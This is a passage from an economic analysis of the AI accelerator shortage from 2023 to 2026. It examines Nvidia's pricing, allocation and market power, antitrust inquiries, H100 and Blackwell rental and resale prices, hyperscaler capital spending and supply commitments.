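Choosing its buyers also let Nvidia spread its platform. An auction would probably have sent more chips to the richest cloud companies, which were designing alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Nvidia could instead supply start-ups, smaller clouds, and companies in fields such as healthcare and robotics, and get more developers used to its software. Nvidia also ran its own rental service, DGX Cloud, on machines it placed in other companies' clouds, beginning with Oracle's. Pascal reports that Huang thought the ideal mix was about 10% DGX Cloud and 90% the cloud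 companies' own services.

Chips sold below the clearing price are in effect a gift to whoever gets them. In the invented market, an allocation of 10,000 chips is worth up to $180 million more than the buyer pays. Slate described a similar puzzle when Microsoft's Xbox sold out, arguing that a higher price would have left the average customer no worse off because shorter queues and a better chance of getting a console would have offset it. But console buyers lose much of the benefit of a low price in time spent queuing. Nvidia chose its buyers, so more of the benefit went to companies that it wanted to help and that might return the favour.

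Scarcity may even have increased demand for the chips. In *Underpricing and Perceived Scarcity*, Okhunjanov, McCluskey and Mittelhammer studied "cult wines" that sell below their resale value and found that the bigger the gap between the two prices, the more the next vintage sold for. Some buyers did hoard GPUs because others couldn't get them. But companies can test accelerators against each other, so scarcity probably adds much less to their appeal than to a wine's.

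These motives are hard to rank because they would mostly lead to the same behaviour, and Nvidia has not explained its prices in these terms. Keeping customers on its platform seems the most important, since losing even a small share of such a fast-growing market would have cost Nvidia more than higher prices would have earned.

### Did Nvidia create the scarcity?

A less charitable explanation is that Nvidia used its market power to keep chips scarce. It did have market power. Robison cites an estimate that it held over 80% of the AI chip market, and Fortune put its share at 90%. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, is also very high for a hardware company.

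| Quarter ending | Nvidia's gross margin |
| --- | --- |
| January 2025 | 73.0% |
| April 2025 | 60.5% (about 71% without the charge for unsold H20s) |
| October 2025 | 73.4% |
| January 2026 | 75.0% |
| April 2026 | 74.9% |

(The figures for April are from Nvidia's quarterly filing, and the others are from its Nvidia (2026) results for the quarter to January 2026.)

At a margin of 75%, customers pay four times what the products cost to make. The H100 may have been even more profitable. Tae Kim, a writer at the financial magazine Barron's, estimated that each one cost $3,320 to make, according to AIwire. At a price of $30,000, that would be a margin of 89%. But Kim's estimate comes from a social media post, and $30,000 was a retail price, part of which may have gone to resellers. If Nvidia received the full $30,000 and made its usual 75% margin, each H100 would have cost it $7,500.

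Economists have a standard formula for how a monopolist sets its price:

(price − marginal cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ *e*,

where *e* is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Treating gross margin as a rough stand-in for the left-hand side, 75% corresponds to an *e* of about 1.33. So Nvidia's margin is about what a monopolist would choose if a 1% price rise lost it 1.33% of its sales.

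That monopolist would have no queue, however, because it would raise the price until buyers wanted only as many chips as it chose to make. Nvidia had customers waiting at its posted price, so it could have charged more and sold just as many. Market power can explain why the H100 sold for several times what it cost to make, but not why customers had to wait for it. Nvidia's margins don't suggest that it raised prices to take full advantage of the Blackwell shortage, either. If a chip costs $7,500 to make, raising its price from $30,000 to $48,000 increases the margin from 75% to 84%. Nvidia's margin stayed between about 72% and 75%, except in the quarter of the H20 charge. This comparison is loose, because Blackwell systems contain more than a chip and their costs changed as production grew.

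Leaving orders unfilled also cost Nvidia money. At a profit of $22,500 per chip, it lost $2.25 billion for every 100,000 chips it could have sold but didn't, unless the buyers waited.

Deliberate rationing can be profitable. *Strategic Capacity Rationing to Induce Early Purchases* models a monopolist whose customers might wait for a lower price. If they fear that the product will run out, they buy at once. Competition makes this less profitable. Nvidia's customers did order early for fear of missing out, but the tactic mainly helps a seller who would otherwise struggle to find buyers at the current price, and Nvidia already had far more buyers than it could supply.

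A shortage can also be unintended. *Creating Sales with Stock-outs* (Debo and van Ryzin, 2009) explains that a firm may have to commit to its output long before it knows demand, so it must weigh the cost of unsold goods against the cost of lost sales. In the simplest version of this problem, where unsold chips are worthless, the best plan is to make enough chips that the probability of meeting all demand equals the gross margin. With a 75% margin, the seller should run out about one time in four. Nvidia's shortage in 2023, after ChatGPT raised demand, could therefore be ordinary bad luck, but limits at Nvidia's suppliers are a better explanation for several years of shortage.

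If Nvidia had wanted fewer chips, it would not have pressed those suppliers for more. Kress said in May 2023 that Nvidia had "procured a substantial amount of supply for the second half" of the year. Pascal had the impression that Nvidia wanted more memory from SK Hynix even after SK Hynix increased production. Nvidia's later commitments, $390 billion by October 2026, are also hard to reconcile with an effort to keep chips scarce.

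In February 2024, however, when customers still wanted more than Nvidia could supply, Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS found that the total of Nvidia's inventory, purchase commitments and prepaid supply had fallen slightly. He suggested that either suppliers were delivering faster, so Nvidia needed to commit less in advance, or Nvidia was getting closer to filling its backlog. Kress replied that Nvidia was shipping stock as soon as it arrived and that its commitments ran for different lengths of time, some for years. That doesn't fully answer him. Nvidia may have been cautious for a few months about how long the boom would last, perhaps because it remembered its recent slump. Such caution could have made later shortages somewhat worse, but it is very different from creating scarcity on purpose.

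### What have competition authorities found?

Nvidia may have kept its prices down partly to avoid trouble with regulators, but they looked into its business anyway. French investigators searched its offices in the autumn of 2023 as part of a wider inquiry into cloud computing, according to the Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Francija preiskala pisarne Nvidie*. That November, Nvidia disclosed in a filing quoted by Evertiq that the EU and China had asked about its GPU sales and its efforts to allocate supply. TechRadar's *Nvidia is booming* reports that Britain later requested information too. Nvidia has since disclosed requests from the United States and South Korea, and regulators' questions have expanded to cover its investments in AI companies and its agreements with them.

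The French inquiry was almost complete by July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). China's market regulator had already announced a preliminary finding in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken the country's anti-monopoly law. The case concerns Mellanox, a networking company that Nvidia bought in 2020 after promising to keep supplying Chinese customers. *China’s regulator finds Nvidia violated anti-monopoly law after preliminary probe* (The Tech Portal, 2025) notes that the regulator did not specify which obligations Nvidia had broken, and that it made the announcement during trade talks with the United States. The law allows fines of 1% to 10% of the previous year's revenue. Even if the finding stands, it concerns merger conditions and is not evidence that Nvidia held back H100s.

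The American investigation concerns rationing more directly. In October 2026, NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* cited two unnamed people who said the Justice Department had explored whether Nvidia unfairly offered larger allocations to customers who also bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from the start-up Groq. The investigation began under President Biden and was still under way at the time of the article. Nvidia declined to comment, and the investigation may never lead to a case.

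Nvidia's investments in its customers have also drawn criticism. In the quarter to April 2026, it put $18.6 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds, including AI developers that may use its chips through the cloud. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) describes complaints that such deals are circular because Nvidia invests in companies that buy its products. LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reports that Nvidia's financing of neoclouds could expose it to an antitrust suit. A seller with a long queue does not need to help customers pay to sell this year's chips. Nvidia may have been securing demand for later years, or trying to depend less on the hyperscalers, as it seems to have done through its allocations.

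If the allegation about networking equipment is true, Nvidia's posted chip price understated what customers paid. At a posted price of $30,000 and a clearing price of $48,000, a company buying 1,000 chips could spend up to $18 million on equipment it had no use for and still be no worse off than at the clearing price. Nvidia would then have been collecting part of the clearing price through equipment sales.

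## What did rental and resale prices show?

Nvidia appears to have sold H100s for less than the market-clearing price, but owners could resell them for whatever buyers would pay. In April 2023 eBay sellers were offering at least eight H100s for between $39,995 and just under $46,000 each, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia's Top AI Chips Are Selling for More Than $40,000 on eBay*. Some retailers had previously charged about $36,000. *GPU Shortage Intensifies*, a newsletter article from later that year, gives an original retail price of around $33,000 and second-hand prices of $40,000 to $51,000, a premium of 21% to 55%.

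If people paid these prices, Nvidia's posted price was too low to clear the market, because buyers wouldn't pay 21% extra for a card that a shop had in stock. But BeInCrypto looked at listings for $42,672 to $45,000 and could not verify any completed sales at those prices. The listings are still decent evidence that the posted price was below the market-clearing price, but a handful of single cards is poor evidence of how much more Nvidia could have charged for hundreds of thousands of them.

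Part of the premium was for immediate delivery. Renting an H100 for six months on a 2023 contract cost roughly $12,000 to $15,000. A buyer facing a six-month wait for a $33,000 card could therefore pay $45,000 to $48,000 on eBay and spend about the same as if it had rented while waiting. Most of the asking prices were no higher than that.

A much larger premium appeared in China in 2026, when US export rules had cut off the legal supply of Nvidia's best chips. Resellers there asked about $3 million for a server with eight B300s, against $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports a similar gap, $2.8 million against $600,000. Buyers in China paid roughly 2.5 to nearly 5 times the foreign price, partly to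 cover smugglers' costs and risks, while H100 buyers in 2023 who didn't want to wait paid at most about 1.5 times the retail price.

### What did it cost to rent an H100?

Far more companies rented H100s than bought them on eBay, so rents are better evidence than eBay prices. SemiAnalysis has tracked the price of one-year contracts since 2023 by surveying cloud companies and their customers, now more than 100 in total. The contract ranges below, from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, leave out the cheapest 25% and the most expensive 25% of the market. All prices are in dollars per chip per hour.

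| Period | One-year contract | On-demand | Composite index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | | |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | | $6.62 |
| April–June 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $3.90 | $4.77 |
| October–December 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.85–3.15 | $3.91 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.84 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | Sold out | $2.80 |

In late 2023 the composite index was more than twice the contract price, because the two measure different things.

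- A list price is what a cloud company advertises. Large customers negotiate, so few of them may actually pay it.
- An on-demand price is for renting by the hour with no commitment. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that providers usually fix this price for long periods and change it only when their chips are nearly all rented or too many are idle.
- A contract price is for a commitment of months or years, usually with about 25% paid in advance. The provider can be sure of its income and charges less. Most rental business by value is done this way, but the two sides negotiate privately and seldom publish the price.

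The composite index combines all of these and gives extra weight to hyperscalers. In mid-October 2026, the median advertised price for an H100 was $3.53 an hour, while an index of neoclouds' actual transactions was $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised price was 29% higher than the transaction price.

Advertised prices can also fail to reflect a change in the market. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the middle of the contract range rose 38%, from $1.70 to $2.35, but the composite index hardly moved. Hyperscalers seem especially slow to adjust. TrendForce cites a Financial Times report that they kept their rates largely unchanged while smaller clouds cut theirs. The long fall in the composite index suggests that some hyperscalers eventually cut their H100 prices.

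The most quoted rent of 2023, $8 an hour for an H100, appears in *$2 H100s* (October 2024), an article by Eugene Cheah, who runs the AI company Featherless AI. Cheah writes that H100s first rented for about $4.70 an hour and then for more than $8, as founders rushed to train models that would impress investors. Companies that needed chips immediately paid this higher price, while those that signed a typical one-year contract in the same months paid about $3. Rents fell by 75% if measured from $8 to the $2 of late 2024, but the price of one-year contracts fell by only about a third.

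Some start-ups paid more than SemiAnalysis's range even on long contracts. Cheah says providers pushed customers to commit for three to five years at more than $4 an hour, typically with at least half paid up front. These customers' prices may have been in the most expensive quarter, which the range leaves out, or the customers may have been too small to feature much in the survey.

### Could an owner make money?

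Before power, hosting and interest, an owner's break-even rent is the price of the chip divided by the number of hours it is rented out. A server with eight H100s cost about $45,000 per chip in 2023. If the owner rents the chip out for 80% of the 35,040 hours in four years, or 28,032 hours, the break-even rent is about $1.61 an hour.

| Years in use | Rented 60% of the time | 80% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
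| 3 | $2.85 | $2.14 | $1.71 |
| 4 | $2.14 | $1.61 | $1.28 |
| 5 | $1.71 | $1.28 | $1.03 |

An owner who borrows the $45,000 at 10% and repays it in equal yearly instalments over four years needs another $0.42 an hour to cover the interest. Electricity adds less, about $0.10 an hour for an H100 drawing nearly a kilowatt at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That brings the total to roughly $2.13 an hour, excluding hosting.

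By this measure, the contracts of 2023 were profitable, those of late 2024 roughly covered their costs, and those of October 2025 would have lost money for anyone who had just paid $45,000 for a chip. Cheah reached a similar result with a different method. He assumed a cost of $50,000, a life of five years, no idle time, and a rent that gradually falls by half. Under those assumptions, an owner needed a starting rent of $2.85 an hour to do better than the stock market, and lost money if it was below $1.65. He also claimed that the early rents brought in over $100,000 per chip per year, which can't be right, since even $8 an hour around the clock comes to about $70,000.

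A company that bought an H100 in late 2023 has probably done reasonably well. If it rented the chip out 80% of the time, on a new one-year contract each autumn at the middle of SemiAnalysis's range of rental prices, it would have collected about $46,800 by late 2026. That is slightly more than the chip's purchase price, but not enough to cover interest and running costs. It could have rented the chip out for a fourth year at around $2.74 an hour, a higher rate than in either of the previous two years, and collected another $19,000.

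The break-even rent shows whether it makes sense to buy another chip, but not whether to keep using one that is already installed, because the installed chip's purchase price has already been spent. Its owner will accept $1 an hour if that covers power, hosting and staff. Rents can therefore fall well below $1.61 even when every H100 is in use.

### Did falling rents show a glut?

Cheah thought the market had gone from shortage to oversupply within about a year, with seven resale markets offering H100s for less than $2 an hour. By August 2024, a customer bidding for a small number of chips for a few days or weeks could get them for $1 to $2 an hour.

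He blamed this mainly on start-ups that had planned to train their own large models. In 2023, many had reserved chips for several years. Then companies such as Meta released good models whose parameters anyone could download, and adapting one of those became cheaper than training a new one. Training even a fairly small model from scratch took 16 servers (128 chips) or more, while adapting an existing model usually took one server and rarely more than four. Start-ups that no longer needed their reserved chips rented them to others at whatever price they could get. At the same time, the largest developers were leaving the public clouds for their own clusters, and chips that Nvidia had delivered late were coming into service. Buyers who only needed inference could also use cheaper chips, such as Nvidia's L40S, which had about a third of the H100's performance at a fifth of the price.

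Cheah estimated that fewer than 50 teams wanted 16 or more H100 servers for training at any one time, and that there were more than 50 clusters of that size. This comparison is weaker than it looks because a single large laboratory could have used 50 clusters of 16 servers. Together they contain only 6,400 H100s, about 4% of what Omdia thought Microsoft had bought in 2023. Cheah was also open that his company benefits from low rents, since it rents the chips it uses and sells inference.

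New supply can explain much of the fall without any drop in demand. TSMC's packaging capacity grew about 2.6-fold during 2024. If the number of H100s for rent doubled in the year to late 2024, which is only a guess, and contract rents fell by a third, total rental spending on them rose by about a third. Contract rents also fell gradually over several quarters, as one would expect if output was catching up with demand that was still growing. The resold reservations are better evidence of hoarding, and they probably pushed hourly prices down faster than contract prices.

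Ageing explains only part of the fall in rental prices. A chip loses rental value when a better one arrives, and Cheah was writing just as Nvidia prepared to ship Blackwell. Most of the fall, however, happened before anyone could rent much Blackwell capacity. The middle of the contract price range dropped by $0.98 between late 2023 and late 2024, then by only $0.30 over the next year, when Nvidia was shipping Blackwell in large quantities. Expectations may account for some of the earlier fall, since a customer signing a one-year contract in late 2024 knew that faster chips would be available before the contract ended.

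The most convincing reply to Cheah is that there were two markets. Large laboratories had little use for small batches of spare chips, and mostly bought their own or signed contracts lasting several years. Hourly rentals came from the remaining chips. Suppose that large customers hold 900,000 of a million H100s on long contracts and the other 100,000 are available by the hour. If start-ups give up 50,000 of the reserved chips, the supply of hourly rentals rises by half, though only 5% of all H100s have moved to the hourly market. The hourly price might crash, but that would be weak evidence about the other 95%.

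Cheah's own account supports this. Most of the underused clusters he describes had 64 to 512 chips, and he expected big clusters to keep renting for $2.90 or more because customers who needed them had no alternative. By then, buyers had also reportedly booked the next year's Blackwell chips. Cheah was probably right that small quantities of H100s had become plentiful and that a newcomer would have been unwise to buy them, but there was no glut of frontier compute.

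### Why did rents rise in 2026?

One-year H100 contracts passed $2 an hour in late January 2026 and reached $2.10 to $2.70 in April, though most people in the industry had expected rents to keep falling as Blackwell spread. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February onwards. When it looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked had none available. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, and others divided up their clusters and sublet them.

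SemiAnalysis attributes this mostly to demand, especially from AI agents that write software and run for long periods. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in one quarter. Laboratories were also renewing the rental contracts on their old clusters, so fewer H100s came back onto the market.

Supply was also lower than it could have been. Memory had become much more expensive, and server builders raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters because the returns no longer looked good enough. They could have bought the servers, so this was closer to a budget limit than a supply limit.

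SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the rental market it reports on. It sells rental price data, helps laboratories find chips to rent, and checks its survey partly against deals it arranges. Its business benefits when chips are hard to rent and few prices are public. Most other price trackers have commercial interests too. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that Ornn, whose index journalists often cite, also matches start-ups to spare capacity, while its rival Silicon Data does not act as a broker.

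Ornn's figures at first disagreed with SemiAnalysis's. iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian report on Ornn's data, says H100 rents fell to about 23% below their January level during the first quarter, when SemiAnalysis's contract prices were climbing. The hourly market may have behaved differently from the contract market, but on-demand capacity is not usually sold out while its price is falling. The investor Tunguz (2026) put Blackwell rents in mid-April at $4.08 an hour, up 48% in 60 days, so hourly prices were also rising by then.

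The evidence is more consistent from the summer on. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that Ornn's H100 rental price rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the neocloud Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October. An executive at the Indian cloud company Neysa told Mint, in *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*, that customers renewing one-year H100 contracts faced increases of 50% to 70%. He sells such contracts but would have little reason to exaggerate a price rise to his own customers.

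Rents rose more for newer chips. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz calculated from Ornn's data that rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. iXBT gives these increases as 143%, 111% and 54%. It may have mixed up two comparisons, because Asianet Newsable gives 143% as the largest gap between actual rents and the rents that steady depreciation would have produced.

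The H100's 35% price increase is in some ways the most informative of these figures. By 2026 the H100 was a four-year-old design, two generations behind Nvidia's newest, and age alone should have made it cheaper. Customers would have had little reason to pay more for it than the year before if they could easily have got Blackwell chips.

### Did the market turn in November?

Some rents fell sharply in November 2026. An executive at an inference company said that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30% to 40% in a few weeks, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which cites The Information. Cheah, still a customer, had just leased two kinds of Blackwell chip for three to five years at up to 20% below October's average. At a trading event for GPU contracts, 59% of attendees wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

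SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also rents out accelerators, and it cut its short-term price for small Blackwell clusters from $15–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) cites analysts at New Street Research who thought SpaceX was bringing small customers' prices closer to what Anthropic and Google already paid, and who did not consider the cut a collapse. Musk's explanation, in EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), was that deployments of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but prices had diverged in the same way in 2024.

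Export policy accounts for part of the fall. On 16 November the US Commerce Department stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced Nvidia chips in other countries. Data centres in Southeast Asia that had rented to them began offering those chips to customers elsewhere. The American rent for a B300 fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19, while rents in China rose. Because the rule moved chips from one group of customers to another, the lower American price is weak evidence of a drop in total demand.

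By early December hourly rents had steadied, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). The table shows the latest prices for each chip.

| Chip | Date (2026) | Price per hour | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | Mid-October | $2.74 | Neocloud transactions, in EconoTimes |
| H100 | Mid-October | $3.53 | Median advertised price, in EconoTimes |
| H200 | 7 September | $4.56 | Ornn's index, reported by 정 |
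| B200 | Early December | $8.92 | Ornn's index, in 中财网 |
| B300 | Late November | $7.19 | Liquid Compute's tracker, in Freedom Bunker |

The B300 is the better chip, so it should not be cheaper to rent than a B200. The two prices come from different trackers, and the discrepancy gives some idea of how uncertain any single figure is. Ornn's B200 price fell 8.8% in mid-November but was still 40% higher than three months earlier.

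中财网 says that at these rents a cloud company recovers the cost of its chips in about nine months. That estimate probably leaves out the cost of the rest of the server. A B300 server costs $96,000 to $150,000 per chip in the United States, and at $7.19 an hour an owner would need 18 to 29 months of uninterrupted rental to earn that back.

Rents may not stay this high. AI companies sell their models' output by the token, a short piece of text. Phillips (2026) found in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that GPU rents rose during 2026 while token prices fell. AI companies therefore have to get more tokens out of every hour they rent. Better software can provide some of that increase, but companies that can't produce enough tokens will eventually have to rent fewer chips.

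## Would more money have bought more computing power?

By 2026 customers were paying more for older chips, so they wanted more computing power than they had. Whether they could have got it by spending more as a group depends on how much money they were holding back and how much more factories could have produced with it.

The largest cloud companies had by far the most to spend. The table's figures up to 2025 are from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The 2026 range adds up the October forecasts of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as listed in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Accelerators account for only part of capital spending, which also includes buildings, power equipment and Amazon's delivery trucks.

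| Year | Capital spending | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | $159 billion | |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $720–740 billion | +73% to +78% |

Other totals differ somewhat because companies define capital spending in different ways. Epoch AI used regulatory filings, added Oracle, and found growth of 72% a year from the spring of 2023 to the end of 2025. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds SpaceX and gives a 2026 total of as much as $828 billion.

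The dip in capital spending in 2023 is surprising because companies were supposedly desperate for chips. Amazon's cloud division and Meta cut their capital spending in the first year after ChatGPT, while Microsoft raised its by 45%, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was soaring, so the cloud companies must have paid for many of their chips by spending less on other things. Amazon's cloud division and Meta had not run out of money for chips, since they were cutting their total capital spending.

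They could also have afforded more for some time after that. In 2025 the four companies generated about $580 billion in cash from their operations and put $416 billion of it into capital spending. This changed in 2026. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell to $62 billion in the year to September, from $209 billion a year earlier.

### Were the cloud companies short of capacity?

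In April 2026 Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told investors that the company expected to be short of GPUs, ordinary processors and storage through at least the end of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion*. In October Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said of the company's cloud division that "overall demand for AWS capacity remains exceptionally strong", according to Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard*.

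Both were defending very large budgets to nervous shareholders. Amazon had just spent about $20 billion more in one quarter than analysts expected. It is also more comfortable to blame disappointing sales on limited capacity than on too few customers.

The companies' actual spending is more convincing, because in 2026 it followed deliveries. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its 2026 spending forecast by $15 billion in July, mainly because capacity was arriving faster, according to *Over $700 Billion for 2026*. Microsoft expected to spend $50 billion between July and September but spent $45.2 billion. 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* reports that Microsoft blamed outside suppliers for delivering some computing capacity late. If budgets had been the limit, faster deliveries would have used up the year's money sooner without raising the total.

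Some of the extra money went to higher prices rather than more computing power. Hood said that higher prices for memory and other components accounted for $25 billion of the $190 billion Microsoft planned to spend, or about 13%. TrendForce reported that contract prices for ordinary memory nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and forecast a further rise of about 60% in the second, which would roughly triple them in six months. Brent Thill, an analyst at the bank Jefferies, said hyperscalers were "having to wait, or spend more to get in", according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost*. This is close to the hypothetical market in which budgets double and only the price rises.

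### Who did run out of money?

Smaller buyers often could not pay. Some clouds offered start-ups three-year contracts in 2023, under which 128 H100s cost about $13.5 million, half of it due before the first training run. University groups were worse off. A server with eight H100s cost at least $360,000, which was probably several years' equipment budget for many of them. Renting eight H100s for a year at $3 per chip-hour cost about $210,000.

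Nvidia acknowledges in its risk disclosures that AI clouds and model developers have real demand but cannot get investment-grade financing, meaning loans on the terms that lenders offer to safe borrowers. According to Realtid's *Nvidias dolda miljardrisk*, Nvidia tries to fix this by promising to pay for part of a new data centre's capacity even if it doesn't use it, which makes lenders more willing to fund the project. In return, Nvidia gets a share of the revenue above a set minimum. In August 2026, it also announced letters of intent with six financial firms for $500 billion in customer financing.

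These buyers were limited by their budgets, but giving them more money would mostly have changed who got the chips, because the factories were already making about as many accelerators as they could get parts for. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers owned 63% of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, which left everyone else competing for the remainder.

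### How does money turn into chips?

An ordinary order reserves chips that factories already plan to make. To raise output, buyers have to change suppliers' plans, usually in one of three ways.

- **Purchase commitments.** The buyer promises to take a certain quantity, often over several years, and the supplier can invest or borrow on the strength of the promise.
- **Prepayment.** The buyer pays part of the price before production, and the supplier spends the money on tools and materials.
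- **Financing a factory.** The buyer pays for a production line and typically gets first claim on what it makes.

All three move the risk of an idle factory from the supplier to the buyer, who may be much better able to bear it. Suppose a new packaging line costs $80 million and would earn $100 million by packaging 250,000 H100s at $400 each. The supplier gains $20 million if the orders come and loses $80 million if they don't, so it should build only if it is more than 80% sure of them. Nvidia, at a profit of $22,500 per chip, would make $5.6 billion on those H100s. Even if it saw only a 5% chance of needing the line, covering the whole $80 million would be worthwhile, provided it could also get the dies and memory.

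The money takes effect slowly, after most of a year for packaging tools and several years for a new logic factory.

Nvidia's own commitments show that the very large sums came late. The January figures below are from Realtid and the later ones are from Tom's Hardware.

| Date | Nvidia's supply commitments | Its data-centre revenue in the next quarter | Commitments ÷ revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
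| January 2023 | $4.9 billion | $4.3 billion | 1.1 |
| January 2024 | $16.1 billion | $22.6 billion | 0.7 |
| January 2025 | $30.8 billion | $39.1 billion | 0.8 |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion | $75.2 billion | 1.3 |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $89.0 billion | 1.3 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $107.6 billion | 2.6 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | | |

At Nvidia's usual margin, a ratio of 1 means the commitments cover about a year of production at that quarter's pace. The ratios are rough because the commitments also include gaming chips. Realtid also cautions that the July figure uses a somewhat wider definition than the January ones. But the change during 2026 is too large to be an accounting effect.

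In both July and October, most of the new money went to memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* puts Nvidia's memory purchase commitments at up to $160 billion in July, including a supply pact with SK Hynix.

The commitments bought few extra chips for the coming year. In August Huang said that customers' plans implied a doubling of demand in Nvidia's next financial year, but that supply would allow growth of only about 70%. By November Nvidia had raised its commitments by 40% and its growth forecast to 75%, which implies about 3% more sales for the year than the August forecast. Some of the new commitments are for later years, so output may respond more by 2028, and some of the money covers higher memory prices. Huang had an interest in describing demand as larger than supply.

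Nvidia's forecast seems to depend on the parts it has secured. It has scheduled $203 billion of the commitments for the financial year that starts in early 2027. At the gross margin of 72% to 73% that it expects, those parts would support about $740 billion of sales. Its sales are on course to reach roughly $424 billion this financial year, and growth of 75% would take them to almost exactly the same figure.

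Some of Nvidia's gains may have come at its rivals' expense. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that Nvidia's purchases leave competitors without enough production capacity. The article cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that in 2027 SK Hynix could charge Nvidia $3.00 to $3.30 per gigabit for the next generation of HBM, and other large customers $3.70 to $4.10. At those prices, Nvidia would save $1,600 to $1,800 on an accelerator with 288 gigabytes.

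Buyers have also begun to pay for capacity directly. Kress indicated in November that Nvidia could give suppliers prepayments or other financial help to expand faster, similar to the reported offers to fund new lines at SK Hynix. A chip designer or cloud company would have little reason to pay for a supplier's factory if it could simply order the memory.

### Was the shortage an earlier failure to spend?

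In 2023, factories could make only what suppliers and customers had been willing to fund one to three years earlier. On this view, the supply limit was an earlier budget limit. The money existed. S&P Global (2026) calculates that in 2021 the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, held cash worth 3.3 times their yearly capital spending, three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom. Yet Nvidia's commitments in January 2023 were only $4.9 billion.

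For 2023, the objection depends on Nvidia having had a lot of foresight. The packaging line in the example looks like a bargain only because everyone now knows that packaging was the part that ran out. Nvidia would have had to pay for spare memory and logic too. If the supply for another 400,000 H100s cost $7,500 per chip, or $3 billion in total, and the chips would have earned a profit of $9 billion, the bet made sense only if Nvidia saw more than a 25% chance of selling them. In 2022, with Nvidia's gaming sales collapsing and ChatGPT not yet released, probably few people inside or outside the company would have put the chance that high. Even if Nvidia should have made the bet, extra money in the summer of 2023 came too late to add much to that year's output.

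The objection is much more convincing for 2025 and 2026. Demand was obvious after May 2023, yet Nvidia's commitments in January 2024 and January 2025 were smaller relative to the next quarter's sales than before the boom. Platformonomics points out that Google took more than a year after ChatGPT to speed up its building noticeably. Suppliers were cautious too. If the $390 billion of commitments had come in 2023 instead of 2026, there would probably be a good deal more memory and advanced logic by now.

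But such large commitments would have been risky, which helps explain why nobody made them. A commitment of several hundred billion dollars in 2023 would have been many times Nvidia's annual revenue, at a time when its largest customers were cutting their total capital spending. The H20 restrictions cost Nvidia $4.5 billion when its commitments stood at just under $30 billion. Even in August 2026, Huang reportedly told senior executives that he was worried about how many wafers and how much memory Nvidia had agreed to buy.

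### Had electricity become the tighter limit?

In November 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast with Sam Altman that a company without enough power could end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". Redmondmag's *Generation AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that this was his problem at the time, and that he was short of "warm shells" (finished buildings with power and cooling) rather than chips. If he was right, buying more chips would have added to Microsoft's inventory without increasing its computing power.

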